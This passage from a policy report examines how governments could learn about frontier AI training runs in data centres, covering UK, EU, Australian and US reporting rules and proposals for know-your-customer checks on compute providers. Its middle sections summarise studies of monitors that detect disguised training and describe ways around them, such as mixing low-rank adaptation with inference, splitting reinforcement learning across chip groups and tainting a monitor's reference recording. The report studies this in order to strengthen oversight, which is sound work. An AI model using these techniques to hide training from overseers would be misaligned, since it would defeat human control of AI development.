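The British and EU security registers are mostly no better than the EU energy database at showing who is responsible for a data centre. They record a company's office and contacts but not its shareholders, while the energy database names each site's owner and operator and shows much more about its size. Australia's security register shows more about control because it records layers of ownership. The security laws add the authority to follow up. A cyber security regulator can demand information and enter the building, whereas an energy official who sees a dense 100 MW site has little reason to ask about its customers. A government would learn more from using both sources, and the simplest way to combine them would be to give the security regulator the site-level energy reports.

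Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed instead to base coverage on what the computers are used for. Their amendment would let ministers order data centres or widely used AI systems to shut down in an AI emergency. Operators of data centres used to train or run AI systems would have to install equipment that let them carry out such an order, keep a secure channel open to the government and hold regular exercises. Failure to comply could lead to up to two years in prison. A colocation company would therefore have a strong reason to find out whether any of its customers was training a model, which it may not be able to detect with its own equipment.

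## What can the US government require operators to report about large computing clusters?

From October 2023 to January 2025, a presidential order required companies to report large training runs and clusters. The Commerce Department sent out one survey under the order and proposed requiring regular reports, but President Trump revoked the order before the proposal became a rule. The legal power behind the survey still exists as of early December 2026, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. No federal rule in force appears to require routine reports about clusters or training runs.

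American rules matter most for visibility because most of the hardware is in the United States. In a 2025 study of large AI clusters, Epoch AI found that the country had about three-quarters of the computing power in its dataset. Most of the owners are also American, so foreign investment review rarely applies to them. To learn about their training runs, the government would need a reporting requirement that binds domestic companies. Such a requirement could also cover some training abroad, since American developers and cloud providers operate in many other countries.

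### The duties in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *EO 14110* on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose reporting duties on AI developers and on the owners of large clusters.

The developer's duty applied to any company developing a "potential dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one. This meant a general-purpose model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a novice design a biological weapon. The company had to keep the government informed about:

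- its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were protected
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what it had done in response.

The cluster duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, whether or not they trained models. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, but not who was using it.

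A developer can't be sure before training which dangerous abilities a model will have, so the order also set numerical thresholds that applied until Commerce chose its own. The reporting requirements covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also covered any cluster that was housed in a single data centre, had network connections of over 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

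### How large is a reportable cluster?

It takes 100,000 H100 chips, at their 16-bit speed, to perform 10^20 operations a second. The table converts the threshold into megawatts of IT load, using the chip figures from the opening section.

| Chip | IT load at the threshold, 16-bit | IT load at the threshold, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 140 MW | 70 MW |
| GB300 | 85 MW | 42 MW |
| Vera Rubin | 63 MW | 14 MW |

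The order did not specify a number format for measuring computing speed, so the owner of a 30 MW Vera Rubin cluster could have argued that it was well below the threshold, while an official using the 8-bit speed would have put it at twice the threshold. Even so, a threshold based on computing speed stays useful longer than one based on megawatts, because it covers smaller buildings as chips improve.

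A cluster at the threshold, running at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. One with 30% of that speed would take a little under 100 days. The owner of the slower cluster would have had nothing to report, but the developer using it would still have had to report the training. For the largest projects, officials could have compared the hardware owner's report with the developer's.

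### One survey, then a proposal for quarterly reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls and studies the defence industry, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey went out on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. BIS collected answers, but the Defense Production Act makes them confidential, so the public doesn't know which companies replied or what they disclosed.

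Unlike a survey, which records plans at one moment, the rule BIS proposed in September 2024 would have required companies to report every quarter (Federal Register, 2024). By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, they would have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any new cluster above the threshold, that they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

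The six-month forecast would have made the rule useful as early notice. If the rule had been in force and OpenAI had planned its GPT-6 Astra run by 15 October 2025, it would have had to report the run then, about three months before training began and nearly 11 months before the release. The quarterly schedule would have worked less well for sudden decisions. A developer that decided on a run in late April and started it on 1 May would not have had to report it until 15 July.

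BIS also proposed changing the definition of a cluster. It would have raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so linked buildings could have counted as one cluster. BIS said owners should ignore the computing speed gained from sparsity, but did not specify a number format.

It was less clear how to count a model trained in stages. BIS defined training to include later refinement, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but applied the threshold to "any AI model training run". A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the first stage and another 8 × 10^25 for the second could have argued that the stages were separate runs, each below the threshold.

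The duty would have applied to anyone located in the United States and to any company organised under American law, including its foreign branches. If OpenAI's American company trained a model at the planned Sydney campus, it would have had to report this to the US government, even though Australian law might not require anyone to tell the Australian government. A subsidiary incorporated in Australia might not have been covered, because it is not a branch.

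BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which would cost very little compared with a frontier training run. The main objections were about design and law. Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a response from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it months in advance, unlike the results of a safety test.

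### Was the Defense Production Act the right law?

The best-known provisions of the Defense Production Act of 1950 let the President subsidise production and require manufacturers to fill government orders first. Biden relied on section 705, which lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer or enforce the Act. The section also allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

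BIS therefore had to explain training reports as a matter of industrial supply. It said the armed forces would need the best models for equipment such as aircraft and satellites, so the government had to know who was building them. It also said the models had to work reliably and resist cyberattack before the armed forces could depend on them, and that defence companies had to prepare for enemies who might use similar models to develop weapons.

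Critics thought this stretched a law about factories to cover AI safety. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that the order relied on a Cold War statute for its testing and reporting requirements. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains more broadly that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

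The objection is much weaker for clusters than for safety tests. An inventory of large clusters resembles the surveys of manufacturers that BIS already conducts, because both show what the country can produce, where and for whom. Quarterly reports on a model's dangerous abilities look more like supervision of a product. The Act's wording is broad enough that BIS might have won on both, especially since the Act defines national defence to include homeland security. But in June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which made BIS's position riskier. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

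Section 705 also has weak penalties. Someone who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would not deter a company spending billions of dollars on chips, so compliance would depend mostly on the threat of prosecution and the company's wish to keep government contracts.

### Foreign customers of American clouds

A separate Commerce proposal, published in January 2024, would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report on AI training. The identity checks came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers for their attacks (Arnold & Porter, 2024). Biden's order extended the requirement to foreign companies that resell American cloud services and added the reports on AI training.

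The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposal would have required every provider to have a written customer identification programme. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, method and source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreigners who ultimately owned the account. Providers would have kept these records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certified every year that the programme was up to date.

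The training report had a narrower trigger. A provider would have had to file one when a foreign customer sought to use its services to train a large AI model that might be able to help with cyberattacks. Commerce planned to define these models later by their technical features. Until it did, Biden's order covered a model that required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold in a single data centre. A foreign developer could therefore have avoided triggering a report by using a slower cluster for longer or splitting the work between sites.

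Under the draft, the report would have identified the customer, disclosed the training run, and given the estimated number of operations and the expected start and finish dates. The provider would have had to file within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. Since a developer normally has to reserve a large cluster before using it, the report could have arrived before training started, but only if the provider knew at that point what the cluster was for. A provider that didn't know but should have known could still have broken the rule.

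Under this proposal, an American provider that rented chips to a French developer to train a model in Virginia would have had to report the run to Commerce. If the developer rented the chips through a reseller in Dubai, the reseller would have had to report to the provider, which would have passed the report on. A provider that learned a reseller was ignoring its duties would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The proposal would not have required a training report if OpenAI rented the same chips, because OpenAI is American. BIS's proposal for quarterly reports from developers would have covered that case.

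A cloud provider could have faced far heavier penalties, including a much longer prison sentence, for failing to report a customer's training run than the customer would have faced for failing to report its own. The cloud proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions, under which a deliberate violation can lead to a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

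Cloud companies objected to the work the rule would require and to the uncertainty about what it would cover. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose, and describes the monitoring and reporting obligations as expansive. Industry groups also warned that foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States. Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would affect and estimated between 25 and 1,837. The upper figure included every telecommunications reseller in the country, in case all of them also resold cloud services.

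The proposal seems to have stalled. FR Tracker, an automated database of federal rules, listed no final rule matching *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) as of February 2026. The identity checks could still go ahead under Trump's 2021 order, which Biden's order amended but did not replace. Trump revoked Biden's order, which had required the training reports, so the reports would need a new presidential mandate or another legal basis.

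### What the revocation removed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in Georgetown University's database of AI laws, still listed the proposal for quarterly reports as unfinished in mid-November 2024. Companies therefore never had to file a quarterly report.

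The revocation removed the instruction to collect the information but left section 705 in place. A 2012 executive order signed by President Obama delegates the section's powers to Commerce for industry studies, so Commerce could probably send AI developers and cluster owners another survey without a new order from the President. It also would not need to finish a rule first, since the January 2024 survey went out eight months before BIS proposed one. In 2024, BIS planned to rely on an approval it already held under the federal paperwork law, so it would not have to seek a new one for each survey.

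BIS still surveys other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defence. A survey of the few companies with clusters above 10^20 operations a second would be much smaller, and it needs only a decision by the administration to go ahead.

### A power that keeps expiring

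Most of the Defense Production Act, including section 705, lapses unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. These provisions expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress renewed them about six weeks later, in November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A defence law then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the report's 2026 update.

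The current deadline comes from a stopgap law that took effect in early September and funds the government until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the Act's expiry to the same day. As of 30 November, Congress had not agreed on what should follow (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The administration had reportedly suggested another extension to 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. The survey power may well continue through short extensions like these, but a company that received a survey during a lapse could reasonably question whether it had to reply.

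The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would renew the expiring powers for longer, until September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) found no companion bill in the Senate as of August. The bill would narrow the President's power to put government orders first and let more officials collect information, including about how agencies plan to use the Act. The Service's summary mentions no change aimed at AI or computing clusters.

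### Cyber incident reports

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) has a firmer basis because Congress wrote the reporting duty into a permanent statute. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gives deadlines of 72 hours for reporting a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours for reporting a ransom payment. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which must first complete a rule defining who has to file.

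CISA missed its legal deadline for issuing the final CIRCIA incident reporting rule. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that the agency sent the final version for review on 1 October, with its scope still open. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still pending on 10 November. In 16 critical infrastructure sectors, CISA's 2024 draft would have covered most companies too large to count as small businesses. Information technology is one of those sectors, so the draft would probably have covered a large data centre operator, but a new company set up to own a single site might not have had enough revenue to qualify.

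Like the British and European incident rules, even a broad final CIRCIA rule would reveal little about ordinary training. CISA's recent changes to its existing form also concern attacks. Mascellino reports that it now collects more detail about attackers' techniques, using a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. For AI, CIRCIA would mainly alert officials quickly if someone broke into a developer's systems and stole a model's weights.

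### Electricity records

Federal electricity statistics come mostly from utilities and power plants. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Energy Department, collects data on utilities' sales to broad groups of customers, such as homes, businesses and factories. A new AI site therefore adds to a utility's reported sales but is not listed separately.

The EIA has the power to survey large electricity users directly, but it must normally consult the public first. In January 2024, it obtained emergency approval to make cryptocurrency mining companies report their electricity use. Riot Platforms, a large mining company, and a Texas industry group sued, arguing that the EIA had bypassed the consultation without a real emergency. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey in February. In March, the EIA agreed to drop it, destroy the answers it had received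 and consult the public before trying again. A similar survey of AI data centres would be less vulnerable to a legal challenge if the EIA held the consultation first, though this would delay the survey by some months.

Requests to connect to the grid provide information earlier, but utilities and regional grid operators hold most of it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission, while states have traditionally governed customers' connections. In October 2025, the Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting users above 20 MW to the transmission system. That threshold is useful for monitoring frontier training because a site of that size with GB300 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 8-bit operations in 100 days.

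Companies also request grid connections for more data centres than they will build. A developer may apply to several utilities for one planned data centre and build wherever the first connection becomes available. A 2025 Texas law requires customers seeking 75 MW or more to disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state, which helps planners remove some duplicates. But a developer can still apply in both Texas and Ohio, often through a subsidiary whose name has no obvious link to AI. A federal official would need the applications from both states, and the names of the companies behind them, to tell that they were for the same project.

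### New bills on AI training

Congress has considered measures that come closer to requiring reports on training itself. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and provide information on request, and could not deploy a model without complying. The ban on deployment would give developers a reason to disclose a model before releasing it, though not necessarily before training it.

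The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let Commerce apply export controls to foreign customers who use controlled chips over the internet, as it already does to those who import them. If Commerce then required a licence, the application could identify the customer and the intended use before any computing took place. American developers would not need a licence to use chips in the United States, so the government would not learn about their training runs through this law.

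This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Supporters would have to introduce it again.

### Speed against durability

A president can create a reporting duty in a day, and the next president can remove it just as fast. Companies knew this in 2024, so with an election due in November, a developer had little reason to build a permanent system for quarterly reports under a rule that might never take effect. The government also lost the chance to compare reports over several years and learn whether companies' forecasts were reliable.

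Legislation lasts longer than an executive order but can take years to produce any information. Biden's order led to a mandatory survey within three months. Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, but more than four and a half years later no company has had to file a report under it, because the duty depends on a rule that CISA has not finished. An Act of Congress on clusters could face the same delay if it left the thresholds and definitions to an agency.

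The executive order partly solved this problem by setting thresholds of 10^26 operations and 10^20 operations a second that applied until Commerce replaced them, so BIS could start asking questions before it had agreed on better definitions. Congress could do the same in the next long renewal of the Defense Production Act by setting an interim threshold and a date for the first report, and letting Commerce adjust both as chips improve. It would also need to exempt the new reporting duty from the Act's expiry date, or the duty would depend on the next funding deadline.

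## Can a data centre or cloud operator tell that a customer is training a frontier model?

A cloud provider can usually tell that a customer has rented enough chips for a frontier training run, and recent tests suggest it could often distinguish training from other work. It normally can't see which model the customer is training or what that model will be able to do. A colocation company knows less and may not even know the developer's name. What operators can tell matters for any law that makes them report their customers. The stalled American proposal on foreign cloud customers, for example, would have penalised providers for missing a training run they should have known about.

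### From the landlord to the developer

Up to four companies can stand between a building and the developer that trains a model in it: a landlord, a colocation operator, a cloud provider and a reseller of the cloud service. One company can fill several of these roles, and a developer that owns its data centre fills all of them.

| Company | What it normally knows | What it normally doesn't know |
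|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Tenant's name, length of lease, size of the power supply | Who uses the computers |
| Colocation operator | Each customer's contracted and actual power use, equipment deliveries, cables into the building | Its customers' customers, traffic between chips |
| Cloud provider | Account holder, payments, type and number of chips, hours of use, traffic between servers | Code, data and model; the final user, if a reseller is involved |
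| Reseller | Its own customer's name, contract and bills | Most measurements from the hardware |
| Developer | The model, the size of the run and its dates | Sometimes who owns the building |

Most of what is known about what cloud providers can see comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with six providers and the privacy policies of others. Providers already record how many chips each customer has and for how long, because they bill for them. A customer can hardly falsify these records, since the provider supplies the chips. Many providers also monitor power use and network traffic to keep their equipment working. A customer can distort those readings by changing how its software runs, but this usually makes it run slower.

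Heim and colleagues found that providers do not look at a customer's code and data without permission unless they must to keep the cluster working or to obey the law. Some chips also offer confidential computing, which uses encryption and isolation to stop even the chip's owner from reading the code and data being processed. In principle, a customer could use the same feature to prove a fact about its training, such as how much computing it used, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

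Large customers often rent "bare metal", meaning whole servers on which they install all the software themselves. The provider then can't rely on software inside the server to report how hard each chip is working, but it still controls the network and can measure how much electricity the servers use.

### Following one run through a leased site

Suppose an investment fund owns a building in Sydney and leases it to a colocation company. A cloud company installs 20,000 GB300 chips there, which need about 42 MW, and rents them all to a reseller for three years. The reseller's customer is a Singapore subsidiary of an American AI developer. The developer spends two months on experiments and then starts a 100-day run. Under the earlier assumptions for 8-bit training, the run would use about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 70% of Grok 4's estimated training compute.

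Under Australia's proposed rules, the colocation company would register the site, but its entry would not change when the training run started. If it also had to report any customer taking more than 10 MW, it would have reported the cloud company months earlier, when the two companies signed their contract. Its electricity readings might not reveal the start of the run either, because the experiments could already have been keeping the chips busy.

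The cloud company might notice a change in the traffic between its servers, but its only contract is with the reseller. The reseller knows the subsidiary's name but has no usage data beyond the bill. Only the developer knows that a frontier run has begun. An official who started with the register would have to question three companies before reaching the developer, and any of them could reply that its contract kept its customer's name confidential. Australia's proposed service-based coverage might add the cloud company to the register, but only if its Australian business was large enough.

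The developer is easier to identify at some sites. If NEXTDC leases halls at its planned campus directly to OpenAI, it will know the developer's name from the start. At a site with resellers, the operator could be as unsure who its customers are as the operator in Good Ancestors' hypothetical cyberattack.

### How training differs from serving users

The simplest clue is the customer's order, which the provider sees before any work starts. A customer that reserves thousands of chips on one fast network for several months could train a large model, whereas one that rents the same number in small groups around the world is probably using them to answer users' questions.

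The pattern of electricity use is a second clue. Training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), although a pause can cut a site's power towards an idle level of 20–25% within seconds. The power used to run a chatbot varies with user demand. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes groups of servers increasing their power use together when millions of people open the same assistant at the start of the working day.

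Training chips also work in step. In each iteration, they all calculate adjustments to the model, then exchange the results before starting the next batch of data. Power rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate, about once a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, the whole data centre's power use jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. Operators can often connect more servers than their power supply could feed at once, because the servers rarely all peak together. Training servers do tend to peak together, which leaves less room for extra servers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres that found about 21% spare room with inference but only 3% with training.

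The third clue is heavy traffic between servers as they exchange results during training, with comparatively little traffic in or out of the building. When a model serves users, separate groups of chips can process separate questions without exchanging data.

A colocation operator's ordinary billing meter shows only some of this, because it normally records averages over minutes. Those averages would reveal a steady load but not a cycle that repeats every second. All three clues are also weaker when a developer trains models and serves users on the same campus, an arrangement that *From Barrier to Bridge* describes as one way the industry may develop.

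### What the tests have found

In 2024, the best evidence that software could recognise training came from experiments on research computers. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that could tell ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy, but warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake led to a report to a regulator. The experiments also mostly used computing jobs that the researchers ran themselves, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

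Four studies from 2026 tested whether a monitor could detect disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. They ran 162 kinds of work, including 20 families of disguise, on nine chip models. They repeatedly wrote new disguises and retrained a classifier to catch them.

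Readings from the chip are convenient, but whoever controls the server's software could forge them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) therefore uses a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200 chip, which recorded the current ten million times a second. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a similar probe, but its monitor learned to recognise the work the operator had declared, rather than training in general, and flagged anything else.

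No government could easily fit a probe to every chip in a large cluster. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter for a whole data centre would be enough to detect training. They simulated the power use, because companies keep measurements from such sites private, and searched the simulated data for the once-a-second rhythm.

| Study | Evidence | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
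|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on up to eight chips | 98.2% accuracy overall; 3.1% of other work wrongly flagged | 43–87% detected in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds, one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected in the hardest case; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated five-minute readings of a whole site | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of readings detected in the hardest case; 87% of runs within a day |
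| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings, one chip | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes detected |

The first two studies had most difficulty detecting low-rank adaptation, a way to adjust an existing model with little computing, when it was mixed in with inference. Low-rank adaptation is a poor way to train a frontier model from scratch. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, even when they had disguised it, because the chips had to communicate. The four methods of disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28–69%. In the simulated data centre, the best disguise varied the amount of work in each iteration, and a small experiment suggested that a developer using it would need 93% more computing to get an equally good model.

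These results do not transfer directly to a real cluster. The largest system measured had eight chips, and a frontier run uses thousands. The site-wide meter would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The detection rate fell to 32% with one-second averages. Batteries that smooth a site's demand to protect the grid could remove the signal altogether, even if the operator was not trying to hide anything.

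More monitors and more frequent readings also mean more false alarms. If every chip in the Sydney example had its own monitor and each raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, officials would get nearly 2,300 an hour. A 1% error rate on five-minute readings means about three false alarms per site per day. Kimpson and colleagues avoided most of these by combining a day's readings before raising an alarm, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. A monitor for a large cluster could likewise require many chips to show the same pattern, though nobody seems to have tested this at scale.

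A monitor that checks work against a declaration must first record the declared work, and an operator can undermine the check by secretly training a model during that recording. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of reference data made the monitor miss all the training in a run that mixed training with inference, and it raised no alarm on the declared work. To prevent this, an inspector would have to control what ran during the recording.

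Better measurements may eventually rely less on trusting the chip's owner. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores tests that measure how quickly a chip completes set tasks, which could indicate how busy it is even if its owner has altered the software.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the picture

In the first stage of training, a model learns from existing data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, such as solving a maths problem. A checker scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is the same kind of computation as answering users' questions.

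A developer can run the two parts of reinforcement learning on separate groups of chips. Suppose it uses 16,000 chips in the Sydney cluster to generate attempts and 4,000 to update the weights, and every chip calculates at the same rate. Over 100 days, the run uses 3.5 × 10^26 operations, but the updating chips account for only about 7 × 10^25. Even a classifier that judged every chip correctly would put the training below a threshold of 10^26, because the chips generating attempts are doing inference.

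None of the four studies tested reinforcement learning. The nearest evidence is from Rahman and Tajdari, who diluted training with up to 20 times as much inference on the same chip. Their existing classifier detected only about half of this disguised training, but retraining it on other disguises raised the rate to at least 87%. This is encouraging for chips that run both training and inference, but it doesn't help when the two run on separate groups of chips.

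A cloud provider could look for regular traffic from the chips that update the model to the chips that generate attempts, which need the new weights. The cluster might also have little contact with the public internet and no daily cycle of user activity. But producing synthetic data or testing a finished model could create a similar pattern. A law would also have to specify whether the compute used to generate attempts counts as training compute. If it does, the size of the customer's contract is a safer starting point than the behaviour of individual chips.

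### The know-your-customer proposals

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) based its proposal on contracts. It suggested that American providers check large customers as banks do, by confirming who the company is and who ultimately owns it, asking what it wants the computing for and whether it will sublet any, and watching for changes. Providers would keep records of this information and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

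They expected few customers to cross the threshold unexpectedly, because anyone buying tens of millions of dollars of computing would talk to a sales team first. For customers whose use grew gradually, the provider would get warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off anyone who crossed it without completing the checks.

Heim and colleagues added a way to check what customers said. The provider would list its clusters that are large enough for frontier training, ask each cluster's customer to declare how they intend to use it, compare the declaration with the cluster's power use and network traffic, and follow up on any mismatch. The 2026 studies tested the comparison step, but there appears to be no published trial of the whole process with real customers.

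### A reporting duty that could work

The main duty should fall on the company that decides who may use the chips, because it knows both the customer and the amount of hardware. This is usually the cloud provider, but it is the developer if the developer installs its own chips in a colocation hall. Colocation operators and resellers would have a smaller duty to identify the next company in the chain, and a confidentiality clause would not exempt them. In the Sydney example, an official could then trace the chain from the building to the developer without negotiating with each company.

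The threshold should depend on how much training a contract would allow, not on what the provider thinks the customer will do. The provider would calculate this with the earlier formula, assuming 40% utilisation. A contract that allowed 10^26 operations within any 12 months would require a full report. That is about 5,800 GB300 chips running for 100 days, or 1,600 running for a year, using 8-bit numbers. Counting renewals over the same 12 months would stop a customer from using a series of short contracts to stay below the threshold.

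A full report would contain:

- the customer's legal name and ultimate owners, and whether it will resell the capacity
- the number and type of chips, where they are, and whether one network connects them
- the start and end dates
- the customer's declared use, including the largest training run it plans
- a contact at the developer who can answer questions about the run.

The provider would file this report soon after signing and before handing over the chips, and would update it if the customer took substantially more capacity or changed its declared use. The report would usually give the government weeks or months of notice that a run was possible. The government would also need the customer to confirm when training started, since even a good monitor can only detect training after it begins.

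A second, lower threshold would let the government add up contracts from different providers. At 10^25 operations, the provider would report only the customer's identity, the chips and the dates. Suppose one developer signs contracts with three providers that allow 4 × 10^25, 5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. None needs a full report, but together they allow 1.2 × 10^26. An office that grouped customers by their ultimate owner would see this total and could ask the developer whether it was planning one large run or several small ones. The total is an upper limit, because the developer might leave some chips idle or use them for other work.

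To keep a run of 10^26 operations entirely off the list, a developer would need to use more than ten providers and stay below the lower threshold at each. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that few companies can supply that much computing and that coordinating so many sites would be slow and hard to hide. The lower threshold would also bring in many companies that will never train a frontier model, so the form should be short. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem of runs spread over several countries.

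An identification number for each cluster would be enough to keep the office from counting the same chips twice when a cloud provider and a reseller both report them. Reporting to one office would avoid a difficulty in Egan and Heim's scheme, in which providers would share information about customers who split their orders between providers. Competition law may restrict rivals from sharing this information, although they can use cryptographic methods to compare two customer lists and reveal only the names on both.

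A company that trains models in its own data centres would report as if its computing division were a separate provider. Its report would be less trustworthy because the provider and the customer would share the same interests. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protections in these cases.

Banking also shows that a reporting duty needs enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Reports then rose sharply, and so did attempts to split payments into amounts below the $10,000 limit. Customers would probably be tempted to split contracts to stay below a compute threshold, so the law should ban this.

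### Objections from customers and providers

Privacy is a serious concern if the rules cover everyone who rents a server, as the American identity checks would have done for foreign customers. It is less of a concern if the duty applies only to customers using hundreds or thousands of advanced chips, because nearly all of them are companies. European data protection law, for instance, protects people's personal data and places fewer limits on information about companies. The report would also contain no prompts, training data or user records, though it might name owners and contacts.

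Trade secrets are harder to protect. A rival could use a list of chips, sites and dates to work out when a developer plans to train its next model and roughly how large it will be. Monitoring could reveal even more. Rahman and Tajdari say their chip readings preserve privacy because they contain no code or data, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used detailed physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks. A probe that takes millions of readings a second is therefore a security risk in itself. Contract reports and slow, site-wide meters are safer. The government could keep the reports in a restricted database with penalties for leaks, but companies would still have to trust it with some of their most valuable plans.

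Cloud providers also fear that customers will stop trusting them. They promise customers that nobody will look at their work, and a duty to classify that work might seem to break the promise. Egan and Heim compare this to the 2016 dispute in which Apple refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, and expect a significant backlash from industry if the rules affect privacy. Some large customers might move to foreign providers or build their own clusters. Limiting the routine duty to facts already in the contract would reduce this risk, and providers could explain in their terms of service exactly what they report. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report an allied country's companies to that country's government instead of the US government, which might reassure foreign customers.

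Smaller providers complain instead that fixed compliance costs favour Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The two-level threshold helps somewhat, because a provider without large clusters would have nothing to report. A small company that rents all its chips to one developer would have to file, but would have only one customer to describe.

False alarms would do the most harm if a classifier could trigger an investigation or cut off a customer automatically. A company running a large batch of inference overnight might lose access to its computers because its power use had a regular rhythm. A provider should use the classifier to decide which declarations to query, and give the customer a chance to explain before reporting a mismatch. Rahman and Tajdari note that a monitor's sensitivity can be adjusted, and that a regulator would probably want to catch every run while a provider would rather not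 bother legitimate customers. The law should therefore set the acceptable error rate, and protect a provider that misses a disguised run after making the required checks.

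## Which training runs would escape notice, and what would close the gaps?

Governments are most likely to miss training runs on rented computers abroad, or runs that use a small part of a large site they already know about. Researchers have focused more on training spread over the internet, but the largest such runs so far used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4.

### Avoidance and evasion

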